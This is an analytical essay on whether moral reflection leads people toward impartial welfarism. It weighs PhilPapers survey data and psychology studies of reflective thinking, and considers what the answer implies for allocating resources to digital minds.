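# Does moral reflection lead people toward impartial welfarism? The evidence and what it implies for digital minds

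## The prediction and what would support it

Impartial welfarism is the view that only well-being matters in itself, and that equal amounts count equally whoever has them. Utilitarians hold this view. Most other people care about well-being too, but they also care about promises, rights and fairness, and care more about their own children than about strangers. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people would keep these further commitments after reflection, the deliberate reconsideration of a moral judgment. Some expect reflection to weaken them until people hold something close to impartial welfarism.

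That expectation supports a prediction about digital minds, which are minds that run on computers, whether AI systems or copies of human brains. The prediction is that idealized humans (people as they would be with full information, clear reasoning and ample time to reflect) would give the world's resources to digital minds that gain far more well-being from them than humans do, even if this left humanity worse off.

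### One hundred units

Suppose the world holds 100 units of resources. Humans turn each unit into 1 unit of well-being, and digital minds turn each unit into 1,000. If humans get everything, total well-being is 100. An even split yields 50 for the humans and 50,000 for the digital minds, or 50,050 in all. If the digital minds get everything, the total is 100,000. More generally, if humans get *h* units, the total is

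*h* + 1,000 × (100 − *h*) = 100,000 − 999*h*

so every unit that goes to humans lowers the total by 999. An impartial welfarist who wants the largest total sets *h* at zero.

Real humans would probably keep a little more than that, because the first resources a person gets do the most good. Suppose that when humans hold *h* of the world's 100 units of resources, they gain 100/*h* from one more unit. That gain is 1 when they hold all 100 units, and it rises as their share shrinks. Digital minds gain a flat 1,000 per unit, since spare resources can always run another copy. Humans then keep resources until 100/*h* falls to 1,000, at *h* = 0.1, or a tenth of one percent of the world's resources.

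A moderate bias toward humans doesn't change the prediction much. If someone counts a digital mind's well-being at a hundredth of a human's, each unit in the simple version still does ten times as much good when it goes to digital minds, so they still get everything. In the version with diminishing returns, humans get 10 of the 100 units. Humans get everything in the simple version only if the weight on digital minds falls below a thousandth. A person can therefore discount digital minds steeply and still reach the predicted conclusion, provided that person adds up well-being and maximizes the total. Someone who gives digital minds full weight might not reach it if they don't think the largest total settles what to do.

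### Super-beneficiaries

The figure of 1,000 is a stipulation, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give reasons to think that such ratios could become real. They call a being far more efficient than a human at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". The term replaces the more pejorative "utility monster", which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, because the theory seemed to require everyone else to give up their resources to such a being. The philosopher Derek Parfit later granted that it is hard to imagine a single life millions of times better than ours, but pointed out that we can imagine a very large population.

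Large numbers are only one of the nine routes to super-beneficiaries that Shulman and Bostrom list. Digital minds may need little energy to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many years of life. Digital minds may also enjoy those years more. Evolution limited human pleasure through hunger, boredom and habituation because pleasure served reproduction, and an engineer would have no such reason to limit it. If each year also contained nine times the well-being, the same energy would produce 1,080 times as much well-being. Other routes depend on other theories of well-being. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could build minds whose wants are very easy to satisfy. If it consists in goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of those too.

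Efficiency differs from moral status, which a being has when its interests count for its own sake. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with more moral status than a human a "super-patient", and they mostly set that possibility aside as controversial. Their argument needs only digital minds that have the same moral status as humans and are far more efficient. They write that once such minds exist, simple utilitarianism implies, assuming everyone complies, that we should transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish when it is no longer useful.

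Shulman and Bostrom argue that people who reject utilitarianism can't ignore this. Many moral theories treat giving away one's own property as optional and taking other people's as wrong. But if a state paid everyone an equal basic income and fast-copying digital minds qualified, the payment would fall below what a human needs to live on. If the state aimed for equal benefit instead, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. One vote per mind would give the digital majority control of taxes and property law. One could object that communities may favour their own members, as states do now. Shulman and Bostrom reply that people once defended the oppression of many human groups in similar terms, and that a digital assistant or administrator may belong to a community more fully than a human stranger on another continent.

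The argument challenges common views, but it falls well short of establishing the 100-unit verdict. Shulman and Bostrom themselves observe that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes, or copy themselves before an election, societies would limit reproduction and adjust voting. A society could apply the same limits to digital minds without treating them as lesser beings.

They also don't recommend handing over everything. They compare giving 100% of resources to humans, 100% to super-beneficiaries, and 99.99% to super-beneficiaries with 0.01% for humans. For a utilitarian who counts total well-being, the last option is about 99.99% as good as the best one. For ordinary humans, it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically richer. The final 0.01% barely changes total well-being, but for humans it is the difference between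 thriving and extinction. Evidence that people would share generously with digital minds therefore supports the prediction much less than evidence that they would accept their own replacement.

### What idealized humans would want

A moral argument for giving way to digital minds is different from a forecast that people would accept it. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources. A reader could find his argument convincing and still expect most people to reject it, however long they thought about it.

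*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, comes closer to the forecast. It proposes that, if there are no objective moral facts, AIs should act on a parliament of the theories that ideally reflective humans would reach, and suggests that the outcome might be to fill space with as many happy digital minds as possible. In its worked example, half of all reflective humans become totalists, who rank outcomes by total well-being, and the rest hold rival views, though these shares are illustrative and not based on data. The essay falls short of the full prediction because it also offers a compromise in which humans keep the solar system. Others expect more of reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that a surprising number of people who read earlier drafts thought that, under the right conditions, even a global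 dictator would work out what makes the future valuable and pursue it. Forethought's essay disputes this view.

The best-known proposal for acting on what idealized humans would want is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there. Giving him box A would grant his request without getting him the diamond. Yudkowsky extends this idea from missing facts to values. A very powerful AI would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement needn't mean a majority vote, since a strong, settled preference in 10% of people might offset a weak, confused one in 60%. Yudkowsky also tentatively suggested that steering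 the world toward one narrow outcome should take more consensus than ruling an outcome out. Giving nearly everything to digital minds is a narrow outcome, so under that rule a modest shift toward impartial welfarism would not be enough to justify it.

The prediction matters in practice because of whose wishes the proposal counts. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, the AI would extrapolate the wishes only of humans alive at the time. Animals and digital minds would get whatever those humans, on reflection, wanted them to have. If reflection leads to impartial welfarism, they could get nearly everything. Arbital also raises the opposite possibility, which it calls the "selfish bastards" problem. In that case, 90% of extrapolated humanity might endorse a world in which they had rights themselves and could create artificial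 people and hurt them. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a grand unifying theory of morality to be found.

### The parts of impartial welfarism

Researchers can't give participants control of the world and observe what they do with it. They can only measure narrower things, so it helps to separate the steps that lead to the 100-unit verdict, each of which a person might accept or reject on its own.

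| Part | What it claims | Someone who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for well-being | Nothing else matters in itself | Keeps a promise although breaking it would do slightly more good |
| Impartiality among people | A stranger's well-being counts as much as a relative's | Saves one daughter before two strangers |
| Neutrality about species | The same pain counts equally in a pig and a human | Gives the human's pain priority because it is human |
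| Neutrality about what a mind is made of | The same experience counts equally in neurons and in silicon | Grants that a copied brain feels what the original feels, and counts it for less |
| Adding up and maximizing | Large gains to some can outweigh any loss to others, and the largest total is the one to bring about | Won't let one person die to spare any number of people a headache |
| Accepting the loss oneself | The verdict still holds when one's own side pays | Agrees with the sums and votes to keep the resources |

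A person can easily accept one of these parts without the others. An animal-rights campaigner, for example, may be neutral about species but reject maximizing welfare outright. Speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species, also differs from bias against minds that run on silicon. A digital copy of a human brain might escape speciesism but still face that bias.

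The fourth part is a moral claim that is easy to confuse with a factual one. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that consciousness does not require biological neurons. They separately propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Someone who gives a chatbot no moral weight because they think it probably feels nothing disagrees about the facts, and may still accept the moral principle. Bostrom and Shulman add that equal status doesn't always call for equal treatment. For example, parents may owe their own child more while granting that other children matter just as much in themselves.

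If the digital minds do not exist yet, adding up welfare also assumes that creating happy minds makes the outcome better. Creating a billion of them would increase the total, but on a strict "person-affecting" view we have duties only to people who exist, so nobody is wronged if the billion are never created. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict view, since it gives us no reason to limit climate change for future generations, but they allow that milder versions, which give existing people some extra weight, may have wider appeal.

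Consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends only on their consequences, does not require everything in the table. Impartial welfarism plus maximizing is one version of it. A consequentialist could also value beauty, equality or the survival of humanity, and leave the 100 units mostly where they are.

Moral psychologists use a different distinction, between instrumental harm and impartial beneficence, and much of the experimental evidence is in those terms. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people in order to help more. Researchers usually test it with sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. In the trolley case, one can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Impartial beneficence is the willingness to make personal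 sacrifices to help strangers, giving them as much weight as oneself or one's own group, for example by donating a large part of one's income to people far away. A utilitarian accepts both when they raise total well-being. Other people might accept only one, such as a callous person who would push the man but give nothing to charity, or a generous person who would donate much of their income but refuse to push him.

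The prediction about digital minds requires both impartial beneficence and some acceptance of instrumental harm. People who give up their own share show something like impartial beneficence. But deciding for eight billion others, many of them unwilling, also means imposing a grave loss on some for the sake of a larger gain to others, which is closer to instrumental harm. A study that finds reflective people more willing to push the man off the footbridge is therefore evidence about their acceptance of instrumental harm, but not about their impartial beneficence.

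### Five questions for every study

1. Which part did it measure? A change in how people treat pigs is evidence about species. It tells us little about silicon, and less about maximizing.
2. In which direction did people move? Reflection might strengthen an attachment to rights or to family as easily as it weakens one.
3. How far did they move, and for how long? The 100-unit case needs an extreme reallocation. A shift of half a point on a seven-point scale, measured ten minutes after reading an argument, is a long way from that.
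4. Did reflection cause the difference? "Reflection" has to mean something definite in each study, such as a philosophy degree, a class discussion or an instruction to think slowly. Comparisons between groups also invite a selection effect, a difference that exists because of who joins a group and not because of what membership does to them. If philosophers turned out to be unusually impartial, impartial people might simply be more likely to take up philosophy.
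5. Did the person judging stand to lose? Dividing imaginary resources between imaginary beings costs a survey respondent nothing. The humans in the prediction would be giving up what they and their descendants live on, and a study comes closer to testing that when its participants pay for their answer with money, food they enjoy or an advantage for their own group.

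## What professional philosophers believe

If reflection pushes people toward impartial welfarism, professional philosophers should show some sign of it. Many of them spend their careers on arguments about rights, well-being and the moral status of animals, and they know the standard objections to each view. The best record of their views comes from the PhilPapers Surveys, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020. In 2020, about three in ten philosophers favoured consequentialism, fewer than one in five thought it wrong to eat animal products of any kind, and about two in five thought that some future AI systems would be conscious.

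### Who answered

Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the 2020 survey. Of these, 6,112 held regular posts in philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK or the US, and the other 1,573 worked elsewhere and had published in English. The survey was completed by 1,785 people (23%). Each was asked 40 main questions and at least 10 of 60 additional questions, which is why 1,741 people gave a view on moral theory but only 1,092 on which beings are conscious.

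Respondents could accept an answer or merely lean toward it, and they could endorse several answers to one question. The usual figures count everyone who accepts or leans toward an answer, so they can add up to more than 100%. A stricter count includes only people who endorsed that answer and no other. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives both figures for every question, including these three:

| Question | Answer | Accept or lean toward | As the only answer |
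|---|---|---|---|
| Moral theory | Consequentialism: only its consequences make an act right or wrong | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| | Deontology: some acts are required or forbidden even when the opposite would do more good | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| | Virtue ethics: the central question is how a person of good character would live and act | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Well-being | Hedonism: a life goes well through pleasant experience | 12.7% | 10.1% |
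| | Desire satisfaction: a life goes well when people get what they want | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| | Objective list: some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Eating animals | Omnivorism: eating meat and other animal products is permissible | 48.0% | 47.1% |
| | Vegetarianism: eating meat is wrong, but eggs and milk are permissible | 26.5% | 23.9% |
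| | Veganism: eating any of them is wrong | 18.4% | 16.5% |

The 23% of invited philosophers who replied may not be representative. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology, the study of reality and of knowledge, made up 1.54 times as large a share of respondents as of those invited. For women, the ratio was 0.77. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers by gender and specialism to correct for this, and the results on ethics changed little. Consequentialism fell from 29.8% to 28.7% and virtue ethics rose from 36.1% to 38.3%, counting people who skipped the question. Reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as whether utilitarians are more likely to answer surveys. The survey was also narrow. Four in five respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the dominant style in English-speaking universities, and the survey included no questions from non-Western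 traditions.

### Moral theory

Consequentialism is the theory that most naturally supports the 100-unit verdict, but the 30.6% of respondents who endorsed consequentialism is a generous estimate of the share of philosophers who might accept that verdict. Almost a third of those respondents also endorsed deontology, virtue ethics or both. Others may value things besides well-being, and Bourget and Chalmers didn't ask which consequences their respondents cared about.

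The other two theories allow generosity toward super-beneficiaries. A deontologist might think we have a strong duty to help them, yet deny that anyone may take the land and energy that living people depend on. A virtue ethicist would ask what a just and generous person would do with the 100 units. That person might share a great deal, or might put loyalty to family and neighbours first. Neither theory supports the inference that we must bring about a division because it produces the largest total. Consequentialism does, but about seven in ten philosophers did not endorse it.

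Their answers to the sacrificial dilemmas are consistent with this. Most (63.4%) said one ought to divert the trolley, but only 22.0% said one ought to push the man off the footbridge, and 56.0% said one ought not to. Philosophers who favoured consequentialism were more likely to favour pushing, with a correlation of 0.42 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Still, 532 philosophers favoured consequentialism and only 382 favoured pushing, so at least 150 consequentialists did not endorse the act their theory seems to require.

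It is debatable which of the two cases is closer to handing the world to digital minds. The 63.4% figure for diverting the trolley might be the better guide, because humans who lost their resources would be bystanders, like the person on the side track, rather than a means of saving others, like the man on the bridge. But diverting the trolley saves the lives of five people who already exist, whereas most of the gain in the 100-unit case goes to minds that nobody has created yet. A philosopher could easily approve of the rescue without thinking that we must create anyone.

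### Well-being

More than half of philosophers favour an objective-list theory of well-being, and only about one in eight favours hedonism. The choice of theory affects what counts as a super-beneficiary. On a hedonist view, a mind in constant bliss qualifies, even if it never learns anything or meets anyone. This is the simplest and cheapest kind to create. On an objective-list view, bliss alone may add little, and the mind would also need the other goods on the list. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could have those too, so rejecting hedonism does not require rejecting super-beneficiaries.

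A theory of well-being also does not settle whether well-being is all that matters. A hedonist about well-being can still think that promises and rights matter in themselves.

A related question was about the experience machine, another of Robert Nozick's thought experiments. While your body lay in a laboratory, the machine would give you any experiences you liked, and they would feel real. Asked whether they would enter, 76.9% of philosophers said no and 13.3% said yes. This suggests that most want more from life than pleasant experience, though a hedonist might also refuse because they have children to look after or don't trust the machine. The question is also about one's own life, so a philosopher who would never enter could still think it very good for a billion digital minds to exist and flourish, especially if those minds had real friends and real work rather than illusions of them.

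### Animals

The question about eating animals comes closest to testing neutrality about species. Philosophers split almost evenly, with 48.0% accepting meat-eating and 44.9% favouring vegetarianism or veganism. But none of the three answers matches impartial welfarism neatly. A person may oppose factory farming because it is cruel and still think that a human's pain matters far more than a pig's. A strict impartial welfarist might accept eating animals that lived good lives and would not have existed if nobody ate meat.

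In December 2019, *PhilPapers survey mini-series* (Pablo, 2019) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus what percentage of philosophers would call eating both animals and animal products impermissible. The 65 forecasters' combined estimate was 42.7%, more than twice the eventual 18.4%. Their estimate was close to the total share who favored vegetarianism or veganism, so they may have accurately predicted how many philosophers would object to eating meat but overestimated how many would also object to milk and eggs.

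Younger philosophers were more likely to favour veganism. Its correlation with year of birth was 0.27, the strongest link to age that Bourget and Chalmers reported. If a long career of thinking about ethics turned people against animal products, older philosophers should favour veganism more, so years of practice clearly don't explain the pattern. Younger philosophers probably arrived with different views, or entered the profession when the arguments were more prominent. Reflection could still have an effect, since older philosophers may have started much further from veganism.

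About half of philosophers (50.7%) also took a non-anthropocentric view of environmental ethics, which holds that nature matters for more than its use to humans, while 42.3% took an anthropocentric view. Some in the non-anthropocentric group will be impartial welfarists who care about wild animals. Others will value forests or species for their own sake. Since a forest has no well-being, widening concern beyond humans can lead away from impartial welfarism as well as toward it.

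### Digital minds

Bourget and Chalmers also asked which groups have at least some conscious members. For future AI systems, 39.2% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward yes, 26.8% rejected the idea or leaned against it, and the remaining third did neither. The share who said yes was similar for flies (34.5%) and much higher for fish (65.3%). For the AI systems of 2020, only 3.4% said yes and 82.4% said no. Philosophers who study the mind were more open to consciousness in future AI systems, with 50.22% accepting or leaning toward it and 22.03% rejecting or leaning against it, according to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025).

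Many respondents chose to answer this question, and people who volunteer for more questions may differ from those who don't. Among those for whom it was compulsory, 37.9% said yes, with those who skipped it included in the total. Reweighting by gender and specialism lowered that share to 35.2%.

A yes answer requires only that some future system have some experience, however faint. It doesn't imply that such a system would turn resources into well-being more efficiently than a human, or that its well-being would count as much as ours.

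A "no" answer is weaker evidence against the prediction than it looks, because whether an AI system feels anything is a factual question, and idealized humans would have full information. Some of the 26.8% who answered "no" might support super-beneficiaries if they learned that they were wrong about the facts.

On mind uploading, which would replace a person's brain with a digital emulation of it, 27.5% of respondents thought the person would survive and 54.2% thought they would die. Someone who thinks the person would die can still grant that the emulation is conscious and matters morally, because the question is about personal identity. But their view makes the 100-unit verdict more demanding, since humans who hand over everything could not then join the digital minds by uploading and share in the gains.

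### How many hold all the relevant views?

Impartial welfarism has several parts, so it matters how many philosophers accept several of them together. Taken separately, about 30.6% of philosophers in the survey were consequentialists, 18.4% thought veganism is morally required, and 39.2% expected some future AI systems to be conscious.

Suppose first that the three views are independent, so that knowing one of a philosopher's answers tells you nothing about the others. Then 18.4% of the 306 consequentialists would be vegans, which is about 56 people, and 39.2% of those 56 would expect conscious AI, which leaves 22. In general,

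0.306 × 0.184 × 0.392 ≈ 0.022

or about 2% of philosophers. At the other extreme, every vegan might also hold the other two views. The overlap would then be 18.4%, and it can't be larger, because no more people can hold all three views than hold the rarest of them. It could also be zero.

The three views are probably not independent, because the same arguments about suffering lead some people to both consequentialism and veganism. If 60% of vegans favoured consequentialism, for example, and 60% of vegan consequentialists expected conscious AI, 6.6% of philosophers would hold all three views. The correlations can't be extremely strong, however, because Bourget and Chalmers listed the strongest ones, down to 0.35, and no pair of these views is on the list. With a correlation of 0.35, roughly 12% of philosophers would favour both consequentialism and veganism, and the share who hold all three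 views can't be larger. That share is therefore probably below 10%.

Even that number is only loosely related to impartial welfarism, and it depends heavily on the choice of proxies. Counting everyone who thinks eating meat is wrong, instead of only vegans, raises the estimate that assumes independence to 5.4% and the upper limit to 30.6%. The proxies would also exclude some impartial welfarists, because they eat meat from well-treated animals or doubt that machines can feel, and include some people who want to keep the world for humans.

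The survey's 100 questions also did not cover impartiality among people, such as whether parents may favour their own child over a stranger, or whether creating happy beings makes the world better. Philosophers' views on these issues can't be inferred from their other answers. Answering required no sacrifice, so philosophers who chose "consequentialism" did not commit themselves to living by it or to supporting their own replacement.

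### The same philosophers eleven years later

A single survey can't show whether reflection changes anyone's mind. Comparing the 2009 and 2020 surveys gives slightly better evidence, because some philosophers answered both, with eleven more years of professional thought in between. The surveys shared 30 questions, including those on moral theory and the trolley problem. The questions on well-being, eating animals and AI consciousness were new in 2020, so they have no earlier results for comparison.

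Bourget and Chalmers measured change by an answer's "swing", which is its relative strength in 2020 minus its relative strength in 2009. According to PhilPeople, relative strength is the percentage of people who chose the answer minus the average percentage across all the answers to that question. Only people who chose a single answer are included in the swing.

Among the philosophers who took both surveys, the share choosing consequentialism fell from 29.4% in 2009 to 23.7% in 2020. Deontology fell from 22.8% to 20.8%, and virtue ethics rose from 16.0% to 18.7%. The average of the three shares fell from 22.7% to 21.1%. Consequentialism's relative strength, which is its share minus that average, fell from 6.7 points to 2.6, a swing of 4.0 points away from consequentialism. The same calculation gives a swing of 4.4 points toward virtue ethics.

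The raw fall in consequentialism was larger, at 5.7 points. But the three theories together lost 5.0 points to combined and other answers, partly because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse more than one view. The swing corrects for this by comparing each theory with the average of the three.

The largest swing in this group was on the trolley problem, at 5.9 points toward not switching. The share who thought one should divert the trolley fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, and the share who thought one shouldn't rose from 6.2% to 10.7%. Answers to this question also depend on which dilemma people read first.

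These shifts are weak evidence against the assumption that reflection leads to impartial welfarism. Philosophers who answer the same long survey twice may not be typical, and their views may have shifted because of age or changes in the profession rather than reflection. A net swing can also hide people who moved in opposite directions. When Bourget and Chalmers compared similar departments instead of the same people, the swing away from consequentialism was only 0.5 points. The small size of the changes may be more informative than their direction. Most swings among the returning philosophers were under 2 points, on every kind of question. If continued reflection pulled people strongly toward one moral theory, eleven years of it should have produced a larger movement.

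### Ethicists and other philosophers

Philosophers who specialize in ethics have presumably thought harder about these questions than those who work on logic or ancient Greek texts. Bourget and Chalmers compared the specialists with other philosophers. They excluded "other" answers, so these percentages are higher than the ones above.

Among specialists in normative ethics, which studies theories of right and wrong, 48.7% endorsed deontology, compared with 37.2% of other philosophers. The specialists were slightly more willing to divert the trolley (87.8% against 82.1%) and slightly less willing to push the man off the footbridge (24.2% against 29.4%). The published list of statistically significant differences does not include one for consequentialism. Specialists in value theory, the wider field that includes ethics, were slightly less willing to enter the experience machine (12.9% against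 16.4%).

Animals are the exception. Only 40.6% of specialists in applied ethics, which deals with practical questions such as abortion and meat-eating, thought it was permissible to eat meat and other animal products, compared with 55.1% of other philosophers. So specialists in practical questions show more concern for animals, while specialists in moral theory are more attached to duties and no keener on maximizing. An impartial welfarist would welcome only the first of these results, whereas someone who believes in animal rights would welcome both.

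Neither result shows that studying ethics changed anyone's views. People who already care about animals may choose to study applied ethics, just as religious people may choose to study the philosophy of religion. In that field, 77.8% of specialists are theists, compared with 17.0% of other philosophers.

### Since 2020, and outside the profession

The answers to the AI question are the most likely to be out of date. Philosophers gave them in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few of them had talked to a fluent chatbot. Still, the 2020 result appears to be the latest for the profession as a whole. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Philosopher Thomas Nagel Rebukes AI Consciousness Claims* (2026) summarizes a November 2026 article in which *MIT Technology Review* used that figure. The article reports that Nagel, who wrote a famous 1974 essay on what it is like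 to be a bat, dismissed concern for the welfare of AI models as idiotic. In his view, a chip could reproduce what a brain does without reproducing what the brain experiences. Some philosophy professors called his certainty "bizarre" and others defended him, so philosophers evidently remain divided, though the percentages may have changed.

A 2025 survey of experts on digital minds is more recent but can't replace the PhilPapers figure. Lucius Caviola, who worked on the survey, says in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* that only some of its 67 respondents were philosophers of mind. People who choose to work on digital minds are also likely to take them more seriously than the average philosopher does.

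The general public's views on AI consciousness are close to those of philosophers. Newsroom America reports a recent poll in which 33% of the US public thought that AI systems would definitely or probably become conscious eventually, compared with the 39.2% of philosophers who accepted or leaned toward consciousness in some future systems. The questions were worded differently, which could easily account for the six-point gap. The public was more likely than philosophers to say that AI systems were already conscious (7% against 3.4%), but this comparison is less informative because the philosophers were judging the much weaker systems of 2020. If professional reflection makes people more open to digital minds, these figures suggest a small effect at most.

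Data on animals are harder to compare because the public answered a much easier question than philosophers, who were asked whether eating meat is permissible. Ladak and Anthis (2021), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey*, found strong support in the US for measures as radical as banning slaughterhouses. Faunalytics' *Animals, Food, and Technology Survey 2020* found that over 70% of participants were uncomfortable with animal farming and two thirds thought people should eat more plant-based food. But a person can feel uncomfortable about farms and still think that eating meat is permissible, as many people who buy it presumably do, so these results don't show that the public is more troubled by farming than philosophers are by meat.

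## Whether philosophical training changes views and conduct

Philosophers could hold different moral views from other people because they have thought harder about moral questions. But philosophy could also attract people who already hold those views or whose temperament inclines them that way. The philosopher William James suspected in 1907 that temperament shapes philosophers' conclusions more than their premises do. Only the first explanation would support the idea that reflection leads people to impartial welfarism.

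### Reflective people and consequentialism

If reflection leads to consequentialism, more reflective people should be more likely to be consequentialists. Psychologists measure how reflective people are with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. When people think aloud while solving such puzzles, those who get them right have usually reconsidered their first answer or given a reason for a different one.

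Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, gave puzzles like this to 1,299 people in two studies and asked for their views on 19 questions from the PhilPapers Survey. Just over half of the 594 people in the first study and about two fifths of the 705 in the second had a philosophy PhD or were working toward one. Everyone else saw the survey questions in plain language. The first study used only three puzzles, and 28% of participants already knew them. For the second, Byrd added 14 less familiar puzzles, most of which needed no arithmetic. In one, participants had to judge whether "roses are flowers" follows from "all flowers have petals" and "roses have petals". It doesn't, because something could have petals without being a flower.

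Livengood and colleagues reported in 2010 that people with philosophical training do well on these tests. Participants in Byrd's first study solved an average of 2.34 of the three original puzzles, compared with 1.98 for Yale students and 1.39 for workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In the second study, people with graduate training scored higher the longer they had studied philosophy, but the number of courses they had taught made no difference. This may be because training makes people more reflective or because less reflective students leave philosophy sooner.

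But the more reflective participants were no more likely to favour consequentialism over deontology. The correlation between correct answers and choosing deontology was −0.06 in the first study and 0.00 on the new test in the second. With 705 people, the margin of error on the second figure is about 0.07 in either direction, so any real link is probably small. The new test could detect links between reflection and other beliefs, since people who solved more of its puzzles were less likely to believe in God (a correlation of −0.35). Byrd's question didn't include virtue ethics as an option, so the results don't show whether reflective people favour it.

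In both studies, people who solved more puzzles were more willing to divert the trolley, but reflection no longer predicted answers to the trolley problem once Byrd controlled for other differences between people. The correlations were 0.14 in the first study and 0.19 on the new test, which matches what psychologists have found among people without philosophical training. Byrd then took the eight views that had the clearest correlations with the puzzles in the second study and added controls, including philosophical training, personality, age, gender, skill with logic and numbers, and a preference for open-minded thinking. Reflection still predicted three of the eight views, which concerned God, whether science describes the world as it really is, and how names refer to things.

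Byrd counted correct answers and tempting wrong answers separately and put both counts into the same analysis. Nearly every answer was one or the other, so people with more correct answers almost always had fewer tempting wrong ones. This makes the separate estimates imprecise, and the analysis could miss a link that exists. For the trolley problem, though, both estimates were almost exactly zero.

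A more serious concern is that the analysis controlled for open-minded thinking, which may be part of reflection. Open-minded thinking was the best predictor of diverting the trolley, with a standardized coefficient of 0.16, compared with 0.08 for a philosophy PhD, which was not statistically significant. Byrd measured it by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "people should revise their beliefs when they get new evidence." Idealized humans would surely do that. So the trolley result leaves room for an effect of reflection in this broader sense, even though skill at trick puzzles adds no predictive power. The same argument doesn't support a link between reflection and consequentialism, because that correlation was already close to zero before Byrd added any controls.

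People who chose to divert the trolley were only somewhat more likely to accept consequentialism, with correlations of 0.25 in the first study and 0.10 in the second, so the two are evidently not the same thing. Byrd concludes that we shouldn't infer that utilitarianism involves more reflection just because reflective people give the "utilitarian" answer to a dilemma.

Byrd also suggests that reflection may lead people to question whatever their family or society takes for granted. For example, the link between reflection and atheism varies from country to country and is weak in societies where few people are religious. If Byrd is right, the effect of reflection depends on a person's starting views. Someone raised to feel attached to family and nation might become less so, while someone raised by committed utilitarians might come to doubt that well-being is all that matters.

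### An interest in numbers

In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson surveyed 314 professional philosophers, most of them professors. The puzzles also failed to predict consequentialism in this group. The survey included the 30 questions from the 2009 PhilPapers Survey and measures of personality, well-being, life experience and numeracy. Yaden and Anderson had predicted that people who are good with numbers would favour consequentialism, since its founders thought of ethics as a kind of calculation.

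They were half right. Philosophers who were more interested in numbers, and who found the tables and graphs in a newspaper story more helpful, were more likely to be consequentialists (a correlation of 0.22) and less likely to be virtue ethicists (−0.25). But philosophers' ratings of their own skill with numbers had no significant correlation with consequentialism, and neither did their scores on the three original puzzles (0.07 for each).

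A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation among philosophers in how far they accept consequentialism, and the cause could run in either direction. People who enjoy numbers may like a theory that compares totals, as in the 100-unit case, or people who accept the theory may learn to enjoy numbers because they need them to work out how to do the most good. If the first explanation is right, some philosophers are consequentialists partly because the theory suits their tastes. It isn't clear that full information and ample time would give everyone else the same taste, so idealized humans might still disagree about consequentialism for reasons that have little to do with how well they think.

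Life experience may matter too. Philosophers who reported a profound religious experience were less likely to be consequentialists (−0.21) and more likely to be virtue ethicists (0.22). None of the five broad personality traits predicted any view, but this is weak evidence against James's view. Yaden and Anderson measured each trait with just two questions, and they set a strict standard to avoid false positives when testing 70 possible answers against every trait. With 314 people, only correlations of about 0.19 or stronger could meet that standard, so personality could easily have smaller effects.

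### Whether expertise makes judgments stable

Expertise might also make people's judgments more stable, since an expert's verdict on a moral dilemma shouldn't depend on which other dilemma they read just before. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this by presenting the same cases in different orders. For example, someone who has just refused to push the man off the footbridge may become more reluctant to divert the trolley, because the two acts now seem alike.

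The order in which the cases were presented affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In a later experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case, but this didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who reported expertise on the specific issue were no less susceptible than the rest.

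The 2020 PhilPapers Survey also found an order effect for the trolley and footbridge cases, so even the profession's majority verdict on diverting the trolley isn't entirely settled. If the order in which people meet cases and arguments affects what they conclude, the same person could reflect carefully twice and reach different conclusions, which is a problem for any forecast of what people would believe after reflection. Idealized humans would be less vulnerable to this than survey respondents, because they could consider the cases in every order and notice when their answers changed. But noticing an inconsistency doesn't settle which answer to give up, since a person who sees that the trolley and footbridge cases are alike could accept both killings or reject both.

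### Meat and charity

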